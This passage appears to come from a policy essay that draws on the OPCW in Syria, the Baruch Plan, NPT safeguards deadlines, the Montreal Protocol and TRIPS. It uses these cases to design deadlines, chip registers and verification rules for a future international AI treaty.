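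In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Fadel Abdulghany of the Syrian Network for Human Rights treats the find as proof of fraud and says the OPCW confirmed this. However, the OPCW's report for May made no finding about intent, and Russia's delegate to the Security Council objected that the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame too quickly. Fraud is still by far the most likely explanation. An honest government might overlook some stores when it has a month to make a declaration, but Assad's government had eleven more years to correct the mistake.

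On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's voting rights and approved a plan to destroy some of the newly declared materials at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus, as AP (2026) reported. The 2021 decision required Syria to meet all three earlier demands before regaining its rights, but in November 2025 the Conference relaxed this condition by letting the Council take progress into account. That seems a reasonable way to treat a government that is revealing its predecessor's secrets, and it gives future governments in the same position a reason to do the same.

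In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first declared chemical weapons destroyed in Syria since 2014. By early November they had found what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the OPCW and Syrian ministers have agreed to speed up the work. The work may never be complete. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he does not expect a fully accurate declaration, partly because Israel has bombed some of the sites.

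### Why the same threat worked only on declared weapons

The earlier inequality helps explain why Assad gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons but kept some back. Suppose an American attack would have meant a loss of 1,000 units for his government, and that refusing to hand over a declared shipment carried a 30 percent chance of one. Inspectors knew exactly what should be on the ship, so the expected loss from refusing was 300. If they had only a 2 percent chance of finding a hidden store, and discovery carried the same 30 percent chance of an attack, the expected loss from hiding it was 6. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a larger threat would not have solved the problem, since even one ten times as great would have raised the expected loss from hiding weapons only to 60.

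The short schedule removed known weapons faster than anyone had managed before, and did so during a civil war. This was valuable even though Syria's declaration was false, because Assad's forces would otherwise have had far more sarin and mustard agent, and the Islamic State group might have captured some of it. But each stage covered only the items Syria had declared, so inspectors could report that all the declared chemicals were gone without knowing what fraction of the real total they made up.

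The inspectors had the right to inspect any site in Syria, but in practice they needed to know where to look, and they needed the government's help to get there safely during the war. They made the large finds only after a new government gave them documents, witnesses and access.

### Hidden chips

A register of AI chips has the same weakness. Suppose a state has a million H100s and registers 900,000 of them within the 120 days the MIRI draft allows. The agency could truthfully announce that every declared chip was under monitoring. But if the state could link the other 100,000 into one cluster, a training run on them would reach the draft's limit in about three hours.

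A large working cluster is easier to detect than hidden sarin because its power supply and heat are hard to hide, whereas bombs can be stored for a decade without electricity. But a state might keep its hidden chips in storage until inspectors had finished their first round of visits. Chips lose value as newer ones appear, so a store that stayed hidden for twelve years would be much less dangerous than Syria's bombs were. The danger would be greatest early on, when the agency would think its register was complete.

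An AI agency would also have evidence that the OPCW lacked. Syria made its weapons in its own secret plants, but only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and they keep sales records. The agency could compare each state's declaration with the number of chips those companies had shipped there. In the example, it would know on the first day that 100,000 chips were missing from the declaration. Some might be broken, scrapped or resold, and smuggled chips would not appear in the records, so the comparison would give a minimum for what was missing and a list of questions to ask.

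The treaty should attach consequences to that gap as well as to late registration. A new member could have limited access to shared models and new chips until inspectors had accounted for nearly all of the expected number. Syria, by contrast, kept its full rights for seven and a half years while the OPCW's questions went unanswered. The penalty for a missed cluster should be much lighter if the state reports it than if inspectors find it, because mistakes are likely in a first register and the agency wants states to report them.

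The agency should also be able to interview engineers and data-centre staff privately, and members should have to protect anyone who reports a hidden cluster. Former weapons experts helped inspectors in Syria, but only after Assad fell. An AI agency would need that kind of help while the government that hid the chips was still in power.

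## Nuclear control: the Baruch Plan's stages and the safeguards deadlines of the NPT

Syria accepted the order of inspection and disarmament that others chose because it faced air strikes if it refused. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union had to agree on an order for nuclear weapons, and neither could force the other. The United States, which had the only atomic bombs, wanted inspection first and disarmament last, while the Soviet Union wanted the reverse. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons give up the right to build them when they join, and must then agree on inspections by a deadline.

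### Bombs last

The idea of stages came from Vannevar Bush, who had run the American government's wartime research office. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan he wrote in November 1945. A United Nations agency would first spread basic scientific information. Inspectors would then gain access to raw materials and factories, while governments gradually shared more practical knowledge. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. A State Department version a month later allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete.

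In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) also called for the United States to release its atomic secrets in steps, starting with only what other governments needed to judge whether the proposal could work.

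Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented the official American plan on 14 June 1946. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), leaves the exact stages to a future charter, but it implies roughly this order:

1. States ratify a charter that creates the authority and defines its powers.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them.
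3. It takes over the management of plants that make material for bombs.
4. Once the whole system works, including punishments for violators, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has, and hands over its remaining knowledge.

The plan set no dates. The last step depended on an "adequate" system of control, and Baruch's speech left open who would decide when it was adequate. He did propose that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator, because time would be short. He thought a state that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within twelve months, perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

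### What each side would have had if the process stopped

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the United States would have given up little in the early stages and could have abandoned the process partway through while losing almost nothing, which they call a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that the plan required them to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

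Zaidi and Dafoe describe the first step as a survey of Soviet resources, but in the text of the speech the survey was to cover the whole world, including the United States. It would still have exposed the Soviet Union far more. The United States had already shown that it had the bomb, while the Soviet programme depended on secrecy, and a list of Soviet mines and laboratories would have identified targets for an attack. The first detailed attack on the plan in *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process.

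The United States would have kept some advantage even after all the stages were complete. Only the authority would have been allowed to research atomic explosives, so Soviet scientists could never lawfully have built a bomb, while American scientists would still have known how to. If the authority had collapsed, the United States could have rearmed first.

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counterproposal five days after Baruch's speech. States would agree never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each state would also have six months to pass its own laws punishing violators, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that June. Two UN committees would organise the exchange of information and oversee compliance, under a Security Council in which the Soviet Union kept its veto.

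Three months was probably enough time to destroy the bombs, since Zaidi and Dafoe report that the United States still had only 13 at the end of 1947. The difficulty was verification, because the June proposal had no working system of inspection. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and the United States would have disarmed while that programme continued. American planners also relied on the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army in Europe, which would have remained in place.

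Each government could therefore see the other's order as a way to gain a lasting advantage. A state that has completed one stage will go on to the next only if

$$qV > W$$

where $V$ is the value to it of the finished agreement, $q$ is the probability that the other side will carry out its part, and $W$ is what the state would have if it left now. Suppose the finished agreement is worth 100 to the United States, which sees an even chance of Soviet compliance. Continuing is then worth 50. If leaving before the survey is worth 40, the United States takes part. But if the survey gives it a map of Soviet sites, leaving might be worth 60, and it would do better to stop. The Soviets, expecting this, would refuse the survey.

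The same survey could also raise the Americans' estimate of the chance that the Soviets would comply. If honest answers raised it to 70 percent, continuing would be worth 70 and the Americans would go on. The UN resolution that created the commission relied on the hope that each completed stage would build confidence for the next. So the stages work when each one increases trust by more than it increases the reward for leaving. Baruch's first stage did badly on this test because one side would have received most of the valuable information.

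### Whether a better order would have helped

Stalin probably would not have accepted the plan's stages in any order. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on late 1946 cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In public, Molotov condemned the American plan as a way to preserve a monopoly. In private, he warned Stalin that the Soviet position was vulnerable because it said nothing about international control, and Stalin let him add a proposal for inspection bodies under the Security Council. The concession made the Soviet case look better, but the bomb programme continued. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

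The American administration was hardly more sincere by then. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it had given up hope of an agreement by mid-1946 and negotiated mainly for propaganda. In December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that international control needed stages, but that any stage favours one side or the other. Balancing these advantages is hard, especially when the two sides disagree about how strong each side is and how much each stage is worth. They class this as a structural obstacle that clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have removed, and they do not propose a better sequence. They think the plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. They also warn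 that this is a single case and that the evidence is much thinner on the Soviet side. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers on AI mostly use the Baruch Plan as a cautionary tale.

In January 1952 the Soviet Union proposed that the ban on atomic weapons and strict international control should take effect simultaneously. That removed the argument over which should come first, but the Soviets also insisted that the control body must not interfere in a country's domestic affairs, and the deadlock continued. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, this second dispute was hard to resolve because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed more of the Soviet Union than Stalin thought safe.

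A more promising idea from the 1946 experts, which Baruch kept, was to spread the authority's plants around the world so that no state could get far ahead by seizing those within its reach if the authority broke down. This reduces $W$ for every state. An AI agency with a joint laboratory could similarly divide its chips among several countries, but it would also need to protect the model weights, because a state could copy them before a breakdown.

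The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative proposes suspending one superpower's membership until the other joins. This settles who is bound first, but not what each must do first after both have joined. If the United States and China both joined an AI agency, small matched steps would be safer than a complete survey followed by a complete shutdown. Each could register its five largest data centres on the same day and halt training there, then move on to the next five, so that neither would learn much about the other before giving something up itself.

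The matching would never be exact, and mistakes could be more serious than in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious level at which more capability stops being useful. A country that gained six months from a badly ordered stage might therefore keep increasing its lead.

### Promise now, inspection later

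The NPT avoided this dispute by exempting the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967. They promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but with no deadline. Every other party agreed to accept inspection by the IAEA and, from the day the treaty took effect for it, not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

The inspections, known as safeguards, require a separate agreement between each state and the IAEA. Article III of the NPT gave the founding parties 180 days from the treaty's entry into force on 5 March 1970 to start negotiating one. A state that joins later must start by the day it deposits its instrument of ratification or accession. The agreement must be in force within 18 months of the start of negotiations. States that join late therefore have their own deadlines, which they did not have under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

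Eighteen months is long enough for a willing government to bring a safeguards agreement into force. South Africa, which had secretly built six atomic bombs and then dismantled them, joined the NPT in July 1991. Its agreement took effect that September, about ten weeks later, even though the country had a substantial nuclear industry to declare.

The NPT specifies no penalty or other consequence for a state that misses the safeguards deadline, and it gives nobody the power to grant an extension. The treaty also has no secretariat of its own to pursue late states between review conferences. The IAEA can offer a late state a draft agreement, but it cannot inspect under that agreement until the state accepts it.

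### North Korea's missing years

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, largely because the Soviet Union wanted it to do so before supplying nuclear power plants. North Korea had just built a small reactor at Yongbyon, which began regular operation in 1986. The reactor's spent fuel contained plutonium, and North Korea was building a plant to extract it.

North Korea's safeguards agreement should have been in force by June 1987. Around that time the IAEA discovered that it had sent the wrong standard text, one meant for individual sites instead of a whole country. It sent the right one and allowed another 18 months. The treaty gave it no authority to extend the deadline, but it could hardly have insisted on the original date after its own mistake. The second deadline passed in December 1988, again without an agreement.

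North Korea then made its signature conditional on the United States removing its nuclear weapons from South Korea and giving an assurance that it would not attack North Korea with such weapons. In late 1991 the United States withdrew the weapons, as part of a worldwide withdrawal of short-range nuclear arms, and in January 1992 it cancelled that year's large military exercise with South Korea. North Korea signed its safeguards agreement the same month, and the agreement took effect on 10 April, almost five years after the original deadline.

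The delay also lasted so long because it did not look unusual. Dozens of other parties were late too, most of them small countries with no nuclear industry, and nobody thought them dangerous. A strict response to North Korea would have meant either pursuing the others too or explaining why North Korea deserved different treatment.

Inspectors arrived in May 1992. North Korea told them it had extracted plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. A bomb needs several kilograms. But samples from the extraction plant indicated that workers had extracted plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste North Korea presented. The inspectors could not tell whether grams or kilograms were missing. The reactor had also shut down for weeks in 1989, long enough for its operators to remove fuel.

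American satellite photographs showed two North Korean sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both, and North Korea refused. The agency's Board of Governors gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March, before the deadline, North Korea gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal.

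The Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April and referred it to the UN Security Council. In May the Council passed a resolution that urged North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. The Board could not have made such a finding while the agreement was late, because North Korea had no safeguards agreement to breach. North Korea faced much more pressure in the year after it accepted inspection than in the five years its agreement was overdue, which gives a government with something to hide a good reason to delay its own agreement.

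North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect. It then claimed a special status, neither fully in the treaty nor out of it, and used this to limit what inspectors could do. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. This agreement was also phased, as the freeze began at once, with inspectors present, but North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium until much of the construction work on the first reactor was complete.

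The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, which was a real achievement. The question about the past was never answered, because the deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea announced its final withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. In September 2026 the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, still ruled out recognising North Korea as a nuclear power or giving it any other special status.

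Admitting North Korea early had some value. If it had stayed outside the NPT, as India, Israel and Pakistan did, it would have had no duty to accept inspectors across the whole country, and they might never have taken the samples that exposed the false declaration. But inspectors were absent during the years that mattered most. Had they been present from June 1987, they could have watched the 1989 shutdown and counted the fuel rods. North Korea might have expelled them or hidden the work elsewhere, but either would have warned other governments three or four years earlier.

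An AI agency would have even more trouble reconstructing past activity. Plutonium waste contains traces that help chemists date it, but a chip holds no comparable record of what it has computed, and a developer could alter or delete its training logs. If inspectors reached a data centre five years late, they might learn very little about the models trained there.

The Chemical Weapons Convention includes its inspection rules in the treaty itself, so a party accepts them when it joins and needs no second agreement. An AI treaty should do the same with a standard set of rules. A state could still negotiate details for its own data centres, such as how inspectors protect trade secrets, but the standard rules would apply until it had finished. A state that delayed would then remain under the less convenient standard rules, whereas North Korea had no inspections under the NPT while it delayed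 its agreement.

### Three late parties, and perhaps only one

In the mid-2000s, more than thirty parties were late in bringing their safeguards agreements into force. At the end of 2025, three parties without nuclear weapons had still not done so, according to the IAEA's safeguards statement for that year, as reported by the Egyptian news site Elbalad in July 2026. The IAEA had counted the same number at the end of 2024.

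Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists four states without a safeguards agreement at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. Of these, only South Sudan has not joined the NPT. Guinea and Somalia brought their agreements into force during 2026, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). That appears to leave Equatorial Guinea as the only NPT party without an agreement, although the IAEA has not yet published its count for the end of 2026.

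Somalia had belonged to the NPT since 1970, so its safeguards agreement should have been in force by early 1972 and was about 54 years late. Equatorial Guinea joined in 1984, a year before North Korea, and its agreement was about 40 years late by 2026.

Neither delay did much harm, because these states have no known nuclear facilities and little or no nuclear material. To build a bomb, a government needs uranium or plutonium and the plants to process it, and it would have to import most of the equipment. The NPT forbids its parties to export such material and specialised equipment unless safeguards cover the nuclear material involved, so a late state cannot legally import what it needs for a weapons programme without accepting inspections.

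The IAEA offers states with hardly any nuclear material a small quantities protocol, an addition to the safeguards agreement that suspends most inspection for as long as they have so little. This saves work on both sides, but the original version suspended too much. In 2005 the Board adopted a stricter text but set no deadline for states to accept it. Eleven states still had the old version at the end of 2025. The IAEA had agreements in force with 190 states and could draw conclusions about 179 of them, all but those eleven.

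An AI agency will probably have many members with no large data centres, and pursuing them all for late paperwork would waste staff time. Formally exempting them would be better than tolerating lateness, because the deadline could then stay strict for everyone else. The exemption should end automatically when a state's chip imports pass a set number. North Korea would not have qualified for the nuclear equivalent after 1986, because it had a working reactor.

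An agreement in force does not guarantee access either. The EEAS statement reports that the IAEA could not verify Iran's previously declared stock of highly enriched uranium in 2025 because Iran would not cooperate, although its safeguards agreement remained in force. But the Board can at least record Iran's refusal as a breach.

### Two ways into the nuclear ban treaty

Frustrated that the five exempted powers had not disarmed, states without nuclear weapons negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. It bans the weapons outright and, unlike the test-ban treaty, did not need any nuclear-armed state to join before it entered into force in January 2021. Article 4 gives nuclear-armed states two ways to join.

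A state may destroy its weapons and end its programme before the treaty binds it, and an international authority then verifies that nothing remains. The state must start negotiating a safeguards agreement within 180 days of becoming a party and bring it into force within 18 months of that date. This route resembles what South Africa did under the NPT. Its weakness is that inspectors arrive after the destruction and have to reconstruct what existed from records and scrap. They managed this in South Africa, where the government cooperated and had owned only six bombs.

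The other route is to join first and disarm by a deadline. On becoming a party, the state must immediately remove its weapons from operational status, for example by taking warheads off missiles. Within 60 days it must submit a plan with dates for destroying them, and the other parties must approve the plan. The treaty left the final deadline to the parties' first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022. The parties set it at ten years from the treaty's entry into force for the state concerned, with a possible extension of up to five years. A state that hosts another country's nuclear weapons, as some American allies do, has 90 days to have them removed.

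Joining before disarming is better for verification, because inspectors could count the warheads before they were dismantled. It also makes the weapons harder to use from the first day, as sealing the weights would for the half-trained model in the earlier example. But the ban treaty allows ten years plus a possible five-year extension, the same limits that the Chemical Weapons Convention set and that the states with the largest stockpiles overran. The ban treaty does not say what happens to a party that has not finished after fifteen years. By their third meeting, in March 2025, the parties had not yet named the authority that would verify disarmament.

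No nuclear-armed state has used either route. The treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, and allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General urged all remaining countries to ratify. None of the nine states with nuclear weapons had signed. They took no part in writing the deadline, so they might be unable to meet it.

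A longer deadline, such as twenty years instead of ten for Russia or the United States, would probably not bring the nuclear-armed states into the treaty. All nine say they need the weapons for their security, and the treaty imposes almost no penalty for staying out. It does not restrict trade with outsiders, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and it reserves no technology for members.

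## Two grace periods for poorer members: the Montreal Protocol and TRIPS

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had the inducements that the nuclear ban treaty lacks. It restricted trade with outsiders, and its richer members later paid for poorer ones to change their technology. It also gave developing countries a ten-year grace period. By their final deadline in 2010, they had almost entirely given up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it covered. The World Trade Organization (WTO) also gave its poorest members ten years under its agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS). That period was due to end in 2006, but the WTO has extended it to 2034.

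### Extra time for small users

In the 1980s manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. Developing countries used much less than rich ones. According to the UN Environment Programme's history, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer 2012* (2012), negotiators argued hard over whether the protocol's controls should apply to developing countries at all, and agreed to apply them later.

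Under the original terms in UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country could delay the controls by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person per year. It had to be under that ceiling when the Protocol took effect for it, or at some time in the Protocol's first ten years, and it had to stay within the ceiling during the delay. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so stockpiled chemicals counted too.

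The ceiling reserved the extra time for countries that had done little of the damage. Under a similar rule for AI, the state with forty data centres would get no grace period. But a limit per person can still allow a populous country a large total. China had about 1.1 billion people in 1990, so its ceiling was roughly 330,000 tonnes a year.

The CFC dates in the table come from *The Montreal Protocol* (2013), a summary on a blog.

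| Step | Developed countries | Developing countries with the grace period |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995 to 1997 |
| Freeze at the baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Cuts | 75 percent by January 1994 | 50 percent by January 2005, 85 percent by January 2007 |
| Complete phase-out | January 1996 | January 2010 |

These targets are much stricter than those of 1987, when the parties agreed only to halve CFC use. Developing countries that joined early had expected to reduce their use after a delay, but they ended up having to stop it entirely. The parties can tighten controls on a chemical the Protocol already covers by a decision that does not need national ratification. In 1992 the developed countries used this power to move their phase-out from 2000 to 1996. Developing countries kept their 2010 deadline because UNEP's *Article 5*, as amended in 1990, applied such changes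 to them only after a separate review. The gap between the two deadlines therefore grew from ten years to fourteen.

The late baseline gave developing countries a reason to use more CFCs before 1997. Suppose a country of 50 million people consumed 5,000 tonnes in 1990 and doubled that by the baseline years. It would still have been under its ceiling of 15,000 tonnes, and its consumption would have been frozen at 10,000 tonnes instead of 5,000. The 50 percent cut in 2005 would only have returned it to its 1990 level. The advantage would have ended in 2010, when its consumption had to reach zero. The problem would be much more serious in an AI treaty that set percentage cuts from a future baseline, with no final limit.

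### Money and trade

In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay for the changes in developing ones. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts pledges up to 2025 at 5.14 billion dollars, less than a quarter of what the United States had spent destroying its chemical weapons by 2011. By June 2026 the Fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, including training technicians and customs officers and creating national ozone offices. More than 90 percent of the money approved for individual countries went to the larger users, and some payments depended on performance.

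In an account of the Multilateral Fund's work, its secretariat says the money removed a barrier to joining. The 1990 amendment recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on this money. A country that has done everything practicable but can't comply because the promised help was inadequate may notify the Protocol's secretariat. The parties then meet to decide what to do, and nobody can start the non-compliance procedure against that country until they do. This links extra time to a specific cause, which is better than granting it to anyone who asks.

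The Montreal Protocol barred parties from trading the controlled chemicals with non-parties, so a country that wanted to keep importing CFCs had to join and accept limits on them. UNEP's history reports that the parties never had to enforce these sanctions, and credits the sanctions with helping to bring in every country in the world. The one exception, which appears in the copy of the treaty in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette, let parties import from a non-party if a meeting of the parties found that it complied fully and had submitted its data. A country could therefore avoid that restriction by following the same rules as members without joining.

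### What happened to late members

Each party reports its production, imports and exports every year. An Implementation Committee, with members from every region, reviews the figures. If a party has missed a target, the committee works with it on a plan to return to compliance and looks for support to carry out the plan. The full meeting of the parties decides on the committee's recommendations. Its possible responses range from technical help to formal cautions and the suspension of treaty rights.

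This is close to what the managerial school recommends, and it worked well on reporting. Four years after the signing, only about half of the members had fully reported their CFC consumption. By June 2010 every party had met its annual reporting duties for 1986 to 2008, according to UNEP (2010). A later UNEP compliance report shows that all 198 parties also reported their data for 2023.

The phase-out of the chemicals also went well. In November 2010 the committee lacked final figures, but trends suggested that all parties would meet that year's phase-out targets, according to its report, published by UNEP. By 2011, according to UNEP's history, the parties together had cut consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 98 percent. Developing countries had cut theirs by more than 87 percent, including a "virtual phase-out" of CFCs, and most parties had met most of their targets well ahead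 of schedule.

The parties also brought several deadlines forward. In 1987 they considered halons, used in fire extinguishers, so essential that they agreed only to freeze them. In 1992 they decided that developed countries would phase them out by 1994. In 2007 they moved the developing countries' phase-out of HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs, from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment until 2040. They promised stable and sufficient funding for this work. The Fund's executive committee then took several decisions on how to help countries meet the new targets, according to its report to the parties, published by UNEP. The HCFC decision shows that a grace period can be shortened, at least when someone else pays for the change.

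The worst known failure came after the deadline. Reported production of CFC-11, once used to make insulating foam, was close to zero by 2010, so emissions should have declined as old foam and equipment leaked what was left. In May 2018, atmospheric scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions had instead risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes, after 2012. A year later, another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

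China inspected its foam industry and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise. The treaty's reporting system had missed the problem because illegal producers don't report what they make. Scientists detected it in atmospheric measurements about six years after it began, and took another year to locate much of it because few monitoring stations were close enough. China had also received more of the Fund's money than any other country. The money helped lawful factories convert, but it could not stop others from using a cheap banned chemical.

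Action plans can also fail. According to UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, in 2025 North Korea was in breach of both the controls and its own plan for returning to compliance.

### TRIPS: from 2006 to 2034

TRIPS took effect in 1995 and requires WTO members to protect patents, copyrights and trademarks to a minimum standard. Rich countries mostly had such laws already, but many poor countries had to write them, set up offices to administer them, and train judges and customs officers to enforce them.

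*After the second extension of the transition period for LDCs* (Hold and Mercurio, 2013) sets out the original deadlines for complying with TRIPS. Developed countries had until January 1996 and developing countries until January 2000. Developing countries got up to five more years to start granting patents on products, such as medicines, that their laws had not previously covered. The least developed countries, which the UN defines by low income, weak health and education, and economic vulnerability, had until January 2006. Meanwhile they had to follow only a few basic rules, chiefly against discriminating by nationality.

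Article 66.1 also provides that the TRIPS Council, in which all WTO members sit, "shall" extend this period when a least developed country makes a "duly motivated request". Syam (2021), in *Need for Extension of the LDC Transition Period Under Article 66.1*, interprets this to mean that the Council may not refuse such a request or attach conditions to it. In practice, members have bargained over every extension.

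| Decision | Who or what it covered | New end date | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Medicines, for all the least developed members | January 2016 | None on graduation from the group |
| 2005 | The Maldives | 2007 | Its expected graduation that year |
| November 2005 | General rules, for all | July 2013 | No weakening of existing laws |
| June 2013 | General rules, for all | July 2021 | Ends early if a country graduates |
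| November 2015 | Medicines, for all | January 2033 | Ends early if a country graduates |
| June 2021 | General rules, for all | July 2034 | Ends early if a country graduates |

In 2005 the least developed members asked for a fifteen-year extension to implement TRIPS. Some rich members offered five years, while others preferred to decide case by case. IP-Watch's *LDCs Agree To Shorter Extension For TRIPS Implementation* (2005) reported that developed countries had suggested reviewing each country's progress. With the deadline and a ministerial conference approaching, the members agreed on seven and a half years for everyone. Hold and Mercurio think this was simply a compromise between five and fifteen, reached without considering how long implementation would take.

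In 2013 the poorest members asked to keep the exemption for as long as they remained in the group, and got eight years. In late 2020 they asked for the same terms plus twelve years after leaving the group, and in June 2021 they got thirteen years, with no extra time for members that leave, according to IISD's *WTO Members Endorse Extended TRIPS Transition Period for LDCs*. Each extension for the whole group has been longer than the last. If the current one runs its full course, an exemption originally set at ten years will have lasted thirty-eight and a half. There may be further extensions, since the Council for TRIPS's *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1* (2021) preserves the right to ask for more time.

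### Why extension became routine

To make use of the extra time, the 2005 decision called for each of the poorest members to submit a list of the technical and financial help it needed, preferably by January 2008, and for rich members to respond. By July 2013 only eight of 34 had submitted one. Hold and Mercurio describe donors' response, even to those eight, as disappointing.

The poorest members argued that they could have carried out TRIPS with enough aid. Rich members replied that they would have given more if the recipients had treated the work as a priority. TRIPS requires developed countries to provide help, but it is unclear whether a donor meets this duty by spending some money or only when the recipient can comply. Poor governments also had little reason to assign scarce staff to an assessment that might bring no money, and many aid officials doubted that stronger patents would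 help poor countries.

The deadline put little pressure on anyone either. Hold and Mercurio argue that no government was likely to bring a WTO case against a very poor country, because the market at stake was too small and the publicity would be terrible. The poorest members expected another extension, and some probably assumed they would never have to comply. Extending the period suited rich members as well, because it spared them a dispute and requests for aid. The 2013 decision dropped the assessments and replaced the ban on weakening existing laws with a statement that the members were determined to keep making progress.

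Hold and Mercurio suggest that the members could have let the deadline pass and promised not to sue for a set period. This would have acknowledged that the poorest countries were not complying, while keeping some pressure on both sides. The OPCW did something similar in 2011, when it left its final deadline in place and managed the delay. Hold and Mercurio also propose phasing in the rules, starting with cheap and useful ones such as basic trademark protection. They admit that a promise not to sue would not by itself produce aid or compliance.

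### The case for more time

Supporters of the extensions argue that the poorest countries were not evading their duties. Syam points out that the transition was meant to let them build a "viable technological base", and drafting laws was only part of that. Countries without skilled workers, capital or large markets gain little from patents, which can make it harder for local firms to learn by copying. Syam quotes a report from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which found that patents do little or nothing to encourage invention in countries where science and technology are weak.

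On this view a fixed date makes little sense, because nobody can know in advance when a country will be ready. South Centre (2021), an organisation of developing countries, regretted that the latest extension was shorter than requested and ended at graduation. Graduation depends on income, health, education and vulnerability, none of which directly measures technology. The argument for exempting medicines is more urgent. *TRIPS transition period extensions for least-developed countries* bases it on the heavy burden of HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis, since patents can keep cheaper versions of drugs off the market.

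The supporters are right that the extensions were lawful and followed the stated purpose of Article 66.1. Even Hold and Mercurio, who want more progress, question whether the full agreement would be useful to countries with so little capacity to innovate or administer it. But Article 66.1 gives no test for when a country has a viable technological base, so any government can plausibly say it doesn't have one yet. The transition has worked as a way to protect poor countries from rules that did not suit them, but it has mostly failed to prepare them for those rules.

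### The two side by side

| | Montreal Protocol | TRIPS, for the least developed members |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | A dedicated fund, with 5.14 billion dollars pledged by 2025 | Aid from individual donors, under a vague duty |
| Intermediate targets | A freeze, then cuts of 50 and 85 percent | None for compliance; the 2005 decision asked for lists of needs |
| Monitoring | Annual figures from every party, reviewed by a committee | Eight of 34 lists of needs submitted by July 2013 |
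| Cost of remaining outside | No trade in the controlled chemicals with members, with few exceptions | Loss of the benefits of WTO membership |
| Who decides on extension | The parties together, with no duty to grant one | The TRIPS Council, which must grant a justified request |
| Result | CFCs almost eliminated by 2010 | Most rules still suspended, until 2034 at the latest under the present extension |

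Staying outside either treaty had serious disadvantages, so this can't explain much of the difference. TRIPS is part of a package that every WTO member accepts, and a country that refused it would have lost its place in the trading system. The treaties differed more in how they treated their members. A country that was late with its CFC cuts had to explain its figures to a committee and agree on a plan. Under TRIPS, a poor country with no patent law had no missed target to explain, and an extension removed even the possibility of a penalty.

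Funding and intermediate targets probably reinforced each other. The Fund could pay for a measurable reduction in a known chemical, and the July 1999 freeze came five and a half years before the first cut, so it showed early which countries were struggling. Under TRIPS, donors had no agreed unit of progress to pay for. The Protocol's voting rules may also have helped. Since 1990, a contested decision has needed a majority of both developed and developing countries, so neither group could have rewritten the schedule alone, though in practice the parties have always decided by consensus.

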